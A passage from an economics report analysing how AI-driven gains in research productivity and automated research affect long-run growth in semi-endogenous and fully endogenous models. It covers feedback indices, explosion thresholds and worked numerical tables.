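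The difficulty index rises with research effort whether or not the research succeeds, so ten years of failure make a project harder. Li (1998), in *Endogenous Growth Without Scale Effects*, pointed out this odd feature and instead tied difficulty to past successes. He also let knowledge spill over between industries, and found that rising difficulty removes the scale effect only if these spillovers are weak enough (φ below 1). If φ = 1, they cancel the rising difficulty, and growth again depends on the size of the population and on research productivity.

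If AI makes each improvement bigger, long-run growth rises in Segerstrom's model but stays the same in Li's. Segerstrom assumes that a large innovation adds no more to the difficulty of research than a small one, while Li assumes that a bigger step makes the next one proportionally harder. Li's assumption seems more natural if difficulty comes from how advanced a product already is.

### The long-run growth rate

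With β = 0, the common idea equation becomes

growth rate of A = δ · X^λ / A^(1−φ)

Steady growth needs X^λ and A^(1−φ) to grow at the same rate. The first grows at λ·gX, where gX is the growth rate of research input, and the second at (1−φ)·gA. Therefore

gA = λ·gX / (1−φ)

δ drops out because it is a constant, and a constant adds nothing to the growth rate of either term. The economy also returns to this rate after a disturbance. Whenever technology grows faster than the formula allows, A^(1−φ) outruns X^λ and growth slows. Whenever it grows more slowly, research input gets ahead and growth picks up.

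δ does affect how high the path lies. Herzer solves the same equation for the level of technology:

A = (δ/gA)^(1/(1−φ)) · X^(λ/(1−φ))

Because the long-run growth rate gA is the same before and after, doubling δ eventually multiplies technology by 2^(1/(1−φ)) relative to the path it would otherwise have followed. That factor is 4 when φ = ½ but only 1.26 when φ = −2.

### One doubling, followed through time

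Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, solves the equation for the years in between. With λ = 1 and 1−φ = 3.1, a value that Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two co-authors estimated for the American economy, research input must grow 3.1% a year for technology to grow 1% a year in the long run. That 1% is roughly the American average for the past half century. Suppose δ then doubles once while the share of people doing research stays the same.

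In this model, the technology level A depends on all past research, with A^(1−φ) proportional to the total, counting each year's research at its productivity at the time. Growth depends on the ratio of current research to that total. On the first day, current research counts double and the total hasn't changed, so growth doubles to 2%.

Research input growing at 3.1% a year doubles in about 22 years, and so does the running total of research. Researchers therefore do as much research in those 22 years as in all the time before. Without the change in δ, the total would have gone from 1 to 2. With it, the new research counts twice and the total reaches 3, which is 1.5 times as large. This year's research still counts double, but growth depends on its ratio to the total, so growth is 2/1.5 = 1.33 times its old rate. Technology is 1.5^(1/3.1) times what it would have been, a gain of 14%.

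Eventually the research done before the doubling is a negligible part of the total. Both the total and this year's research are then twice what they would have been, so growth is back at 1%, and technology is 25% higher for good. In between, growth follows

gA / (1 − ½ · e^(−λ·gX·t))

where t is the number of years since the doubling and gA is the long-run rate. The table, calculated here from this path, sets it beside a fully endogenous economy that also starts at 1%. In that economy nobody changes jobs and the product range doesn't respond to cheaper research, so growth simply doubles.

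| Years since δ doubled | Growth, semi-endogenous | Growth, fully endogenous | Technology gain, semi-endogenous | Technology gain, fully endogenous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00% | 2.00% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 1.58% | 2.00% | 8% | 11% |
| 22 | 1.34% | 2.00% | 14% | 25% |
| 50 | 1.12% | 2.00% | 21% | 65% |
| 100 | 1.02% | 2.00% | 24% | 172% |
| Eventually | 1.00% | 2.00% | 25% | No limit |

The fully endogenous economy achieves in 22 years the technology gain that the semi-endogenous economy approaches but never reaches. After ten years, though, the two economies' gains differ by only about two and a half percentage points.

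In the 1992 model, higher productivity drew more people into research, which made the gain larger. This doesn't happen in the long run in Li's model, where the share of workers doing research depends on impatience, population growth, the step size and the markup, but not on δ. Innovations eventually arrive at the old rate, so leaders last as long as before and an innovation is worth the same relative to the wages it costs. People may move in and out of research along the way, which would change the shape of the path but not the final 25% gain.

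### How long the fading takes

Jones measures how fast growth falls back using the half-life, the time growth takes to get halfway to its long-run rate. In the example, growth falls from 2% to 1.5% in 13 years. He calculates the half-life for several values of 1−φ, always starting from 2% growth with a long-run rate of 1%. The final gains in this table are this report's own calculations.

| 1−φ | Growth of research input needed (λ = 1) | Half-life | Technology after a doubling of δ, compared with no doubling |
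|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2% a year | 203 years | 32 times |
| 1 | 1% a year | 41 years | 2 times |
| 3 | 3% a year | 14 years | 1.26 times |
| 5 | 5% a year | 8 years | 1.15 times |

When 1−φ is 0.2, a level effect is so large and lasts so long that people alive today have no reason to distinguish it from a growth effect. The dispute between the two families of models therefore matters in practice only if ideas get harder to find fairly quickly.

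The 203-year half-life can mislead, however. For a doubling of δ, the half-life is ln(1.5)/(λ·gX), so for a given λ it depends only on how fast research input grows. Jones took 1−φ = 0.2 from computer chips, whose density rose about 35% a year. Together these figures imply that research input grew about 7% a year, far faster than 0.2%, which gives a half-life of less than six years. A one-off gain fades sooner when research input grows faster, because the research done before the gain quickly becomes a small part of the total.

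### Telling the two apart

Atkeson, Burstein and Chatzikonstantinou (2018), in *Transitional Dynamics in Aggregate Models of Innovative Investment*, made a similar comparison in a much richer model, in which both new and existing firms innovate. They permanently raised research labor by 10%. In the version with creative destruction, productivity after twenty years was 2.2% above its old trend if past ideas help new research almost in full proportion (φ = 0.96, which behaves like a fully endogenous model for the first century), and 1.7% above it if ideas get harder to find (φ = −1.67). After a hundred years, the gains were about 10% and 3.5%. They concluded that uncertainty about φ matters little for a twenty-year forecast but a great deal for judging whether a policy is worthwhile.

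That conclusion holds less well in their version without creative destruction, where research raises productivity faster and the twenty-year gains were nearly 6% and about 3%. When Atkeson and colleagues let research spread over a growing range of products, as in Howitt's model, the gain was only about half a percent, and almost all of it arrived within twenty years. The extra research went into more products, much as it does after a general subsidy in the model of Aghion and colleagues. So a gain that fades quickly wouldn't prove that ideas are getting harder to find.

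If AI doubled δ, technology in the semi-endogenous example would grow on average 1.8% a year in the first decade and 1.5% in the second, against 2% in both for the fully endogenous economy. The second-decade gap of half a percentage point is about as much as growth has varied in the past. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones, 2002) gives American growth in income per person as 2.20% a year in the 1950s and 1960s and 1.74% after 1970. An economist who saw growth double and then fall slightly in the second decade could blame a recession, an oil shock or the statistics.

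Level effects can also follow one another closely enough to look like a steady trend. Jones breaks down the growth in American income per person since the 1950s, which has been roughly 2% a year. Rising education contributed about 0.5 points, a larger share of people in work 0.2, better use of talent and other resources 0.3, and a rising share of people in research 0.7. Population growth contributed only 0.3 points, and it is the only source that can continue indefinitely. Several of these numbers are rough (he "pencils in" the 0.3 for better use of resources), but the conclusion doesn't depend on their exact values. If the semi-endogenous model is right, more than 80% of American growth over those decades came from level effects.

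The comparison is also harder to make because the 1% baseline may not last. Sustaining it requires research input to grow 3.1% a year, but the number of researchers in the rich countries of the OECD grew only 2.8% a year from 2003 to 2018, down from 4.1% a year from 1981 to 2003. If research input eventually grows no faster than a population growing 1% a year, long-run technology growth falls to about 0.3% a year.

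If growth in research input slowed to 1% a year on the same day that δ doubled, then by the formula growth would start at 2%, return to 1% after about 21 years and keep falling. Without the doubling, growth would by then have been about 0.7%, so the doubling would still be adding 0.3 points to annual growth, even though somebody who remembered 1% as normal would conclude that the effect of AI had worn off. The final gain would still be 25%.

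### Research productivity that keeps rising

Everything so far has concerned a single doubling. If δ itself grows at a constant rate gδ, it no longer drops out of the derivation, and the long-run rate becomes

gA = (gδ + λ·gX) / (1−φ)

Atkeson and colleagues include a term of this kind, which they interpret as scientific progress that firms can use for free. In the example, δ would have to grow 3.1% a year indefinitely, doubling every 22 years, to raise long-run growth from 1% to 2%.

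In the fully endogenous model, growth is proportional to δ, so it reaches 2% after δ doubles once, 4% after the second doubling and 8% after the third. The semi-endogenous economy grows 1.6% a year after the first doubling and 1.9% after the second, and never exceeds 2%. If research tools improve steadily, growth rises without limit in the fully endogenous model but only to a higher constant rate in the semi-endogenous one.

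Jones thinks education cannot keep raising research productivity, so better-trained researchers cannot substitute for more of them. Twenty years of schooling makes someone more productive, but only by a fixed amount, and the next generation starts again from zero. The same argument applies to any AI tool that stops improving. A system that triples every scientist's productivity, and still only triples it in 2080, has a level effect and does not permanently raise the growth rate.

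AI systems do keep improving, and each generation builds on the last, but that improvement also takes research, so it needs its own explanation. Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, therefore give AI's contribution its own growth equation, whereas most earlier work had treated AI as a tool that simply makes research more efficient. In simulations fitted to American data, they find that AI on its own may not speed up the discovery of ideas indefinitely, and that any burst of very fast growth is likely to be short. They conclude that a growth explosion is "not imminent", though other combinations of parameter values do produce one. The formula changes more radically if machines do the research and investment supplies more of them, because gX then no longer has to follow the population.

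Even a lasting rise in growth wouldn't show which model is right. Growth that moved from 1% to 2% and stayed there could come from a single doubling of research productivity, δ, in a fully endogenous economy, or from a doubling every 22 years in a semi-endogenous one. Telling them apart would require a separate measure of research productivity, to see whether it jumped once or climbed steadily over those decades.

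## Accumulable research inputs and the condition for explosive growth

If machines can do the research, the size of the population no longer limits research input. A country willing to pay for it can double its stock of computers next year, which it can't do with its scientists. Economists call inputs like computers accumulable because people can build them up by investing part of the economy's output.

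Research then becomes part of a loop. Higher output funds more machines, the machines do research that improves technology, and better technology raises output again. Growth doesn't have to speed up. If a 10% improvement in technology funds enough machines to improve technology by another 5%, the next round adds 2.5%, and the gains add up to 20%. If the machines improve it by another 12% instead, each round is bigger than the last and growth speeds up.

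### Type I and Type II explosions

Aghion, Jones and Jones distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but stays finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Among writers who predict a "technological singularity", Vernor Vinge seems to have had Type II in mind in 1993, while Ray Kurzweil, who expects a singularity around 2045, seems to mean Type I.

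The simplest Type I explosion doesn't need automated research at all. Suppose machines can do every task in the production of goods, so that

Y = A · K

People invest a share s of output, and machines wear out at a rate d. Capital then grows at s·A − d, and output grows at

growth rate of Y = g + s·A − d

where g is the growth rate of A. In an ordinary economy, adding machines without adding workers helps less and less. Here machines can build and run more machines, so investment never loses its effect.

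Suppose people invest 20% of output, machines wear out at 5% a year, and $100 of machines produces $35 of output a year. If technology never improves, output grows 2% a year indefinitely. If technology improves by 1% a year, output grows 3% at first, 10% after 70 years and 24% after 140. The growth rate keeps rising but is always finite.

For a Type II explosion, suppose people make the goods and machines produce the ideas:

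Y = A · L

new ideas per year = K · A^φ

With a constant population, output is proportional to A, and machines come out of output. As a shortcut, then, replace K with A. This gives

growth rate of A = c · A^φ

where c is a constant. If φ is above zero, technology grows faster the more advanced it is. The quantity A^(−φ) falls by the same amount, φ·c, every year. It therefore reaches zero at a definite date, and it can be zero only if A is infinite. The number of years until then is

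t* = 1 / (φ · initial growth rate of A)

If φ = ½ and technology initially grows 2% a year, the singularity occurs after 100 years. Growth reaches 4% a year after 50 years, 8% after 75 and 40% after 95.

The shortcut exaggerates the speed because building machines takes time. Aghion, Jones and Jones show that the singularity still happens when capital has to catch up. In a calculation for this report that ignores depreciation, the lag lengthens the wait for the singularity from 100 years to 200.

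Infinite output is physically impossible, and Trammell and Korinek treat these cases as benchmarks. An economy might follow such a path for a while, until land, energy or something else that had never been scarce enough to matter began to limit its growth.

### The feedback index

In a real economy, people and machines both make goods, and both do research. Aghion, Jones and Jones allow for this with the equations

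Y = A^σ · K^α · L^(1−α)

new ideas per year = K^b · S · A^φ

Here S is the contribution of human researchers, and both S and the population are constant. The exponent σ measures how much technology raises output, and it equals 1 if a 1% improvement in technology raises output by 1% with the same machines and people. In a model by the economist Joseph Zeira, α is the share of goods-making tasks that machines do. Similarly, b is the share of research tasks that machines do, multiplied by λ if researchers duplicate each other's work.

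The feedback index is

Γ = [σ/(1−α)] · [b/(1−φ)]

The first bracket gives the effect of technology on capital. A 1% improvement in technology immediately raises output by σ%. Capital then grows in proportion to output, which raises output again, for a total gain of σ/(1−α)%. With σ = 1 and α = ⅓, output and capital both end up 1.5% higher.

The second bracket covers the step from capital back to technology. With 1% more machines, the economy produces b% more ideas a year. If ideas get harder to find, this eventually raises technology by b/(1−φ)%, just as a one-off gain in research productivity raised it by a fixed proportion in the semi-endogenous model.

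A 1% improvement in technology therefore leads to a further improvement of Γ%.

- If Γ is below 1, each round is smaller than the one before. With a constant population, growth slows toward zero, and with a growing population it settles at a steady rate.
- If Γ is exactly 1, growth is steady even with a constant population.
- If Γ is above 1, there is a Type II explosion.

In the economy where people make goods and machines produce ideas, α = 0 and σ = b = 1, so Γ = 1/(1−φ). This exceeds 1 whenever φ > 0, which matches the earlier result.

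Explosive growth doesn't require machines to do all the work. If α, b and φ are all ½ and σ = 1, then Γ = 2, even though people still do half the work in both goods production and research. This is possible because ideas are nonrivalrous, so doubling both technology and machines can more than double output with the same number of workers.

A similar loop may have run before, with people as the accumulable input. In Michael Kremer's 1993 model, more output fed a larger population, which had more ideas. Trammell and Korinek point out that it is the same model with people in place of machines. Kremer used it to explain why population growth had sped up over about a million years.

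### Proving the condition

Trammell and Korinek give a quick way to see where the threshold comes from. If capital stays proportional to output, it is also proportional to A^(σ/(1−α)). Substituting this into the idea equation gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^((1−φ)(Γ−1))

The exponent is positive only if Γ is above 1. But in an explosion capital can't keep up with output, so this is not a full proof.

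Aghion, Jones and Jones published a full proof in 2019, but its last step was wrong. Philip Trammell noticed the error and wrote a correct version. In December 2025 Jones gave the problem to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro as a test, and the model's answer makes up most of Jones (2026), *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*.

The trick is to work with k = K^(1−α) and a = A^(1−φ) instead of K and A. Leaving out depreciation, the two equations become

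yearly change in k = c₁ · a^n, with n = σ/(1−φ)

yearly change in a = c₂ · k^m, with m = b/(1−α)

Each variable now depends only on the other, and m times n equals Γ. Dividing one equation by the other eliminates time and shows how k and a grow relative to each other. Once a is large, the result is

yearly change in a ∝ a^η, with η = m(n+1)/(m+1)

This is the same kind of equation as in the simple Type II example, and a becomes infinite at a finite date if η > 1. This condition holds when m(n+1) > m+1, which simplifies to mn > 1, or Γ > 1. Depreciation doesn't change the threshold because it grows only in proportion to k, and investment eventually grows faster than that.

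The proof also gives a rough idea of timing. In the example where machines do half the work everywhere and Γ = 2, the growth rate of A rises only with the fourth root of A. If technology starts out growing 1% a year, growth reaches 2% after 200 years and the singularity comes after 400 (a calculation made here, ignoring depreciation). An economy can therefore meet the mathematical condition for explosive growth and still grow at ordinary rates for centuries. How soon growth speeds up noticeably depends mostly on how fast technology is already growing.

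### When ideas get harder to find quickly

Suppose machines do all the research and people make all the goods, with λ = 1 and the American estimate of 1−φ = 3.1. Γ is then only 0.32, and accumulation doesn't make growth explosive. With a constant population, growth slows: if capital stays proportional to output, technology growth falls from 1% a year to 0.5% after about 48 years and 0.3% after a century.

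Trammell and Korinek reach the same conclusion about automating research alone. But automation raises the long-run growth rate if the population is growing, because research input then grows with output as well as with the number of people. With population growth of 1% a year, technology growth rises from about 0.32% to 0.48% a year.

The picture changes if machines also make a larger share of the goods. This table, calculated here, keeps σ = 1 and λ = 1:

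| Share of goods tasks done by machines (α) | Share of research tasks done by machines | Γ |
|---|---|---|
| ⅓ | All | 0.48 |
| ½ | All | 0.65 |
| 0.8 | Half | 0.81 |
| 0.68 | All | 1.01 |
| 0.9 | Half | 1.61 |

With ideas this hard to find, automating all research leads to explosive growth only if capital's exponent in goods production is also above two thirds. Today it is about one third. This is why Trammell and Korinek consider automated production the more reliable route to very fast growth.

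Natural resources weaken this only a little in their model. Land and other resources earn less than 5% of income, so α could rise to about 0.95 once machines replace workers. Automating about 16% of research would then be enough. But if production came to need resources in fixed proportions, growth would eventually slow unless people kept finding ways to use them more efficiently.

Even with Γ far below 1, automated research could produce a very large level effect. Trammell and Korinek combine two estimates to gauge its size. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about ten million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers worldwide. The stock of chips had been doubling about every ten months. After three more years at that pace, it could run about 120 million. If they all did research, total research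 input would be 13 times what people alone provide, and by the calculation used for the semi-endogenous model, technology would eventually be about 2.3 times as high as otherwise.

That boom could also bring forward the automation of goods production, which would raise Γ. This seems to me a serious gap in any argument that stops at Γ = 0.32, since research is one of the things that changes α.

Trammell and Korinek give several reasons why 0.32 could be too low for machines. People can't merge their brains, so a bigger research effort means more people duplicating each other's work, while a bigger computer system might duplicate less. The quality of human researchers may also have fallen as more people entered research, whereas a company can run many copies of its best model. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu estimate that without this decline in quality, the ratio λ/(1−φ) would be about 0.6. With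 α = ⅓, fully automated research would then give Γ = 0.9, just under the threshold.

Aghion, Jones and Jones are more cautious about how much AI can change φ. If research gets harder because nobody can learn everything that earlier researchers discovered, an AI that can read all of it would help. If it gets harder because the easy ideas are gone, AI faces the same problem as people do, even if it is better at finding the ideas that remain.

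### Linked research sectors

An economy-wide average hides large differences between fields. Chip research seems to have had much better returns than research in general. Jones's value of 0.2 for 1−φ, taken from computer chips, puts λ/(1−φ) at about 5. For AI software, Trammell and Korinek report estimates somewhat above 1. These are also the two fields that determine how much research AI can do.

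Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, build a semi-endogenous model in which research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive. They identify two feedback loops that can offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In the technological loop, better chips and software increase the number of AI researchers, who then improve chips and software further. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough.

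*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) measures AI progress by A, the computational efficiency of an AI that can already do research as well as a person. Doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, so the research workforce can grow without new hardware.

Whether growth explodes depends partly on the share of tasks that AI does in each sector. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* summarizes a calibration of the condition for explosive growth that uses published estimates of the returns to research. In that calibration, growth becomes explosive once AI does 13% of tasks, if automation proceeds equally in all sectors.

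A simplified version of the model, derived here, shows how the figure can be so low. Suppose the number of AI workers equals the number of chips times their quality times the efficiency of the software, and AI does a share f of the tasks in chip research, software research, general research and goods production. The returns to research are 5 for chips, 1.3 for software (an illustrative value, since the estimates are only known to be above 1) and 0.32 for everything else.

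If the number of AI workers rises by 1%, research input rises by f% in each field. Chips eventually get 5f% better, software 1.3f% and general technology 0.32f%. Output rises by 0.32f% because of the better technology and by another f% because AI also makes goods, and the extra output buys more chips. Together, the better chips, better software and extra output raise the number of AI workers by a further 7.62f%. The loop sustains itself if this further rise is at least 1%, so the threshold is f = 1/7.62, or about 13%.

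The same sum can be done for automation in only some fields:

| What AI does | Strength of the loop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All general research, nothing else | 0.32 | Growth settles |
| 8% of tasks everywhere | 0.61 | Growth settles at 2.4 times the rate without AI |
| 12% of tasks everywhere | 0.91 | Growth settles at about 10 times the rate without AI |
| 20% of chip research, nothing else | 1.0 | Threshold |
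| All software research, nothing else | 1.3 | Explosion |

The growth rates here are for total output with a growing population. They show why World Commerce Review calls the effect of automation "highly convex". Raising the share of automated tasks from 8% to 12% increases growth far more than raising it from zero to 8%, because each extra task strengthens a feedback loop that is already close to sustaining itself. The growth rate with 8% of tasks automated is therefore a poor guide to what happens at 13%.

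Chip research matters most in this calculation, since automating a task there strengthens the loop five times as much as automating a task in goods production. World Commerce Review uses a slightly different calibration and puts the ratio at about ten. Either way, the result depends heavily on the estimate for chips. Trammell and Korinek note that the estimated return of 5 assumes the chip industry didn't benefit from discoveries made elsewhere. If the true return were 1, the threshold would rise from 13% to 28%.

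The strength of the loop is also a poor guide to its speed. Software can improve much faster than the rest of the economy, because the computation needed to reach a given AI capability has roughly halved every year. Suppose AI takes over software research while software is improving at that pace, with a fixed number of chips and the return of 1.3. The formula for t* then gives a singularity after about six years if λ = 1 and twelve and a half years if λ = ½ (calculated here). With a return of 1.1 and λ = 1, it would take about 16 years, and with a return below 1 there would be no singularity. The uncertainty in the estimates easily covers that whole range.

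### What the low threshold assumes

A threshold as low as 13% is possible only if plentiful AI work can make up for scarce human work. In the Cobb-Douglas form used so far, doubling the number of AI workers always raises research input by the same percentage, however few people do the remaining tasks. Aghion, Jones and Jones show that if the tasks are harder to substitute for each other than in the Cobb-Douglas case, partial automation never leads to an explosion.

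It can still lead to a burst of very fast growth, whose length depends on how severe the bottleneck is. Suppose AI's tasks initially account for 20% of the value of all work, which gives the loop a strength of 1.5. As AI workers multiply, human tasks become relatively scarce and AI's share of the value falls. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.9 (1 is the Cobb-Douglas case), the loop falls below the threshold after the AI workforce has grown about ninetyfold. If the elasticity is 0.5, the loop falls below the threshold after the workforce has grown by only about two thirds. Both figures are derived here from the simplified version. Jones and Tonetti fit a model of this kind to historical data and find that the acceleration is "remarkably slow".

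Research may also need information that only the wider economy can produce. Trammell and Korinek suggest that AI has advanced quickly in part because developers could train it on the internet, and that further progress may require data on what people learn while doing their jobs. In that case, millions of AI researchers would eventually have to wait for the rest of the economy to produce that data.

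People could also save less as they got richer, which would weaken the economic loop. Trammell and Korinek find that lower saving can't prevent ever-faster growth once machines can do all the work of production, unless people become less and less willing to postpone consumption as their incomes rise.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* raises a different problem, which applies even if AI can do everything. The equations behind Γ assume that each improvement starts contributing to the next one immediately. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a new AI system before the system can do any research, and a new generation of chips takes years. The time needed to go around the loop once is called the generation time.

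In a 1985 example by Ray Solomonoff, computers double in speed after two years, and AI researchers running on them then work twice as fast. The next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. This is possible only because the generation time shrinks toward zero.

If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, there is no singularity, no matter how large the improvements are. For example, if each generation takes at least three months and doubles the efficiency of AI, efficiency grows at most 16-fold a year, which is extremely fast but still exponential. If the improvements get larger with each generation, growth can keep accelerating, but output stays finite at every date. The paper therefore predicts faster-than-exponential growth for a time, then fast exponential growth once the generation time stops falling, and then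 a plateau.

This is a good objection to taking t* literally, and it applies to factories and power plants at least as much as to software. It is a weaker objection to using Γ as a threshold, since a self-amplifying loop will still speed up growth until the delays start to matter. The paper points out that if AI merely made research ten times faster, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

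The results also depend on the semi-endogenous idea equation. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* points out that under this equation the economy is short of research workers, so supplying them through automation speeds growth up dramatically. Partial automation can therefore make growth explosive in the same family of models in which a one-off gain fades. In the fully endogenous models φ is 1, so the formula for Γ divides by zero, and the effect of accumulation depends on how the growing research effort spreads across products.

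## Accumulable research inputs in fully endogenous models

In a fully endogenous model, growth depends on research per product line. If machines do the research, total research input can grow as fast as the economy. The outcome then depends on how fast the number of product lines grows, and on whether each improvement takes more machine work as technology advances. One equation, assembled here from several models, covers both:

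growth rate of A = δ · K / (A^c · Q)

K is capital, and a fixed share of it does research. Q is the product range. The exponent c measures how much costlier research gets. At c = 0, a 20% improvement always takes the same amount of machine work. At c = 1, it takes twice as much once technology has doubled. (λ is 1 here, so machines don't duplicate each other's work.)

Output is

Y = Q^v · K^α · (A·L)^(1−α)

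where v = 1/(θ−1) is the value of variety. Better technology makes each worker count for more, so σ in the feedback index equals 1−α. In the examples the population is constant, people invest 25% of output, machines wear out at 5% a year, α is ⅓ and technology starts out growing 2% a year, unless stated otherwise.

### When research gets costlier in step with technology

In Howitt's *Endogenous Growth and Cross-Country Income Differences*, firms buy research with final output, the same good that people consume or turn into machines. Research inputs can therefore accumulate even without AI. Trammell and Korinek point out that many creative-destruction models work this way, and that economists call them "lab equipment" models.

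These models don't explode because Howitt assumes that c = 1. He attributes this to increasing complexity: the further technology has advanced, the more resources the next advance takes, in exact proportion. He also ties the number of products to the number of people. Growth then depends on K/(A·L), which is capital per effective worker. In any economy where people still make some of the goods, this ratio settles down, because faster technical progress spreads the capital more thinly. It stops changing when

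s · k^(α−1) = d + n + g

where k is K/(A·L), s the share of output invested, d depreciation and g the growth rate of technology. Solow's model contains the same equation, but with g fixed from outside.

The feedback index is exactly 1. If technology improves by 1%, output and capital eventually rise by 1%, so the economy can spend 1% more on research. But research also costs 1% more, so the growth rate stays the same.

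If δ doubles, technology growth jumps from 2% to 4% on the first day. Capital then grows more slowly than technology, so capital per effective worker falls by about a fifth, and growth settles at 3.2%. If research uses a share of output instead of a share of capital, growth settles at 3.6%, since output per effective worker falls less than capital does. Both long-run rates are calculated here with the share held fixed. In Howitt's full model, firms also change how much research they do, which alters the size of the gain but doesn't make it fade. When research uses capital, income growth barely changes during the adjustment, from 3.3% on the first day to 3.2% in the long run.

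In fully endogenous models where research uses capital, anything that raises capital per effective worker also raises growth permanently. *Capital Accumulation and Innovation as Complementary Factors in Long-Run Growth* (Howitt and Aghion, 1998) emphasizes that a subsidy to capital accumulation therefore raises long-run growth, which earlier models had ruled out. In the paper's example, raising the investment share from 25% to 30% lifts long-run growth to 2.4%, whereas in Solow's model it would raise only the level of income.

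Small departures from c = 1 change growth only slowly. If c = 0.9, so that Γ = 1/0.9, or about 1.11, growth explodes in principle, but it takes 250 years to rise from 2% to 4% even if capital keeps pace with technology. At c = 1.1, growth fades, and it takes 500 years to halve. At c = 0.5, however, the same calculation gives a singularity after 100 years, so a large departure matters within a few generations.

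### One country or the whole world

Howitt mainly studies how countries differ, and his results make it harder to say what a growth effect looks like. In his model, each innovation brings a product up to the world technology frontier, wherever the innovator lives. A country that innovates more often has more up-to-date products, but it can't outgrow the frontier indefinitely.

His calibration for the United States has 2% growth and a displacement rate of 3.6% a year, which implies average productivity of 64% of the leading edge. If research productivity doubled in one small country while its research effort stayed the same, its productivity growth would jump to 4%, and the excess over 2% would halve in less than seven years. Average productivity would settle at 78% of the leading edge, a permanent gain of about 22% (calculated here).

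An economist studying that country would see growth double and then fade back to normal, as in a semi-endogenous model, even though growth in this world is fully endogenous. Every country that does research shares the lasting increase in growth, which is proportional to the innovating country's contribution to the frontier and therefore very small if that country is small.

If AI raises δ everywhere at once, the gain doesn't fade, because the world as a whole behaves like the closed economy in the example, with growth of 3.2% or 3.6%. So comparisons between countries that adopt AI early and late could miss a growth effect entirely.

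### Dearer work or more work

The assumption that research gets more expensive as technology advances can mean two things. In the 1992 model, an improvement costs more in terms of goods only because researchers' wages rise, while the work required stays the same. Howitt assumes that each improvement takes more work.

These two explanations imply the same costs while people do all the research. They imply different costs once machines do it, because the price of an hour of machine work need not rise with technology. If an improvement takes a fixed amount of work and only the price of that work has been rising, automating it stops the rise in cost, and c drops to zero. If successive improvements take more and more work, c stays at 1 and growth stays steady.

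This is the most important assumption in applying Howitt's model to AI, and it is easy to miss because his equations contain no human researchers for machines to replace. Anyone who believes that ten researchers can keep improving a product by 2% a year forever should expect ten equally able machines to do the same, at a price that doesn't follow wages. That belief implies that growth would not stay steady, as it does in Howitt's model.

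### Cheap machine research on a human-sized product range

Suppose, then, that c = 0 and that the number of products still depends on the number of people. Perhaps each product needs a human founder, or people have time for only so many different things. The equation becomes

growth rate of A = δ · K / L, with a constant number of people per product

Capital per person rises with technology, so machines do more and more research on each product line. This speeds up growth, and faster growth leads to more machines, which speed it up further. Because φ is effectively 1 and nothing offsets it, Γ is infinite.

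With capital taking time to build up, technology growth in the example rises from 2% to 4% after about 31 years, to 8% after 50 and to 20% after 62. The singularity comes after a little over 70 years. Doubling δ at the start brings it forward to about 45 years. (These are simulations made here, with a constant share of capital in research.)

The same assumption, φ = 1, is what makes a one-off gain permanent in fully endogenous models.

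Trammell and Korinek give a reason to doubt that firms would let this happen. If improvements arrived ever faster, an innovator's expected lead would shrink to zero, and nobody would pay to develop the next one. They consider this, rather than a lack of resources, the main limit on growth in creative-destruction models.

Their argument holds in Howitt's model but seems to depend on the model's rising research costs. In the 1992 example, investors needed a return of 16%, of which 5% was interest and 11% compensated for the risk of displacement. If technology doubles while a unit of research costs the same in goods, the leader's profit doubles relative to the cost of research, so more researchers enter until the required return is 32%. At an unchanged interest rate, the displacement rate rises to 27%, and the average lead falls from nine years to less than four.

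Each firm holds its lead for less time, but each year in the lead earns more profit. Firms keep funding research as long as profits cover its cost, and profits are a roughly constant share of output, so research spending grows with the economy. A rising interest rate would slow this growth but not stop it. By this reasoning, which goes beyond what Trammell and Korinek derive, business stealing alone does not prevent the explosion.

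Faster creative destruction could prevent automated research from raising long-run growth if innovators had costs that machines can't shrink. For example, a firm that needs six months to build a production line can't recover its investment in a three-month lead. In the two-stage model of Aghion, Jones and Jones, human researchers are such a cost.

### When machines launch products too

The explosion above assumes that machines improve products but never create new ones. A machine that can do everything a research team does could presumably also start a new product. Aghion, Jones and Jones speculate that once machines handle imitation and learning, the remaining researchers would work almost entirely on new products, and that the potential for new product lines would do more than ever to offset the diminishing returns to improving old ones.

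Free entry determines the number of products, Q. Firms launch products until the value of a new one equals the cost of launching it, F, measured in goods. That value depends on sales per product, Y/Q, so Q grows in proportion to Y/F. When people launch the products, F rises with wages, and Q grows only as fast as the population because Y divided by wages does. If machines launch products at a constant cost in goods, Q grows as fast as output and capital.

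If the number of products, Q, grows in proportion to the number of research machines, K, then research per product line, K/Q, stays constant, and so does the rate at which each product improves. Fully endogenous models reply to Jones with the same argument about human researchers.

But variety now adds more to income than it did before, because the range is no longer limited by the number of people. More machines launch more products, which raises output, which pays for more machines. Putting Q proportional to K into the output equation gives

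growth rate of Y = (1−α) · g / (1 − α − v)

where g is the growth rate of quality on each line. The formula works only if α + v is below 1. At θ = 4, the value that Aghion and colleagues use, v is ⅓, so with α = ⅓ income grows twice as fast as quality. An economy whose products improve by 2% a year grows by 4%.

| Elasticity of substitution (θ) | Value of variety (v) | Growth of income if quality grows 2% |
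|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.2 | 2.9% |
| 4 | 0.33 | 4% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 8% |
| 2.5 | 0.67 | Rises without limit (Type I) |
| 2 | 1 | Infinite at a finite date (Type II) |

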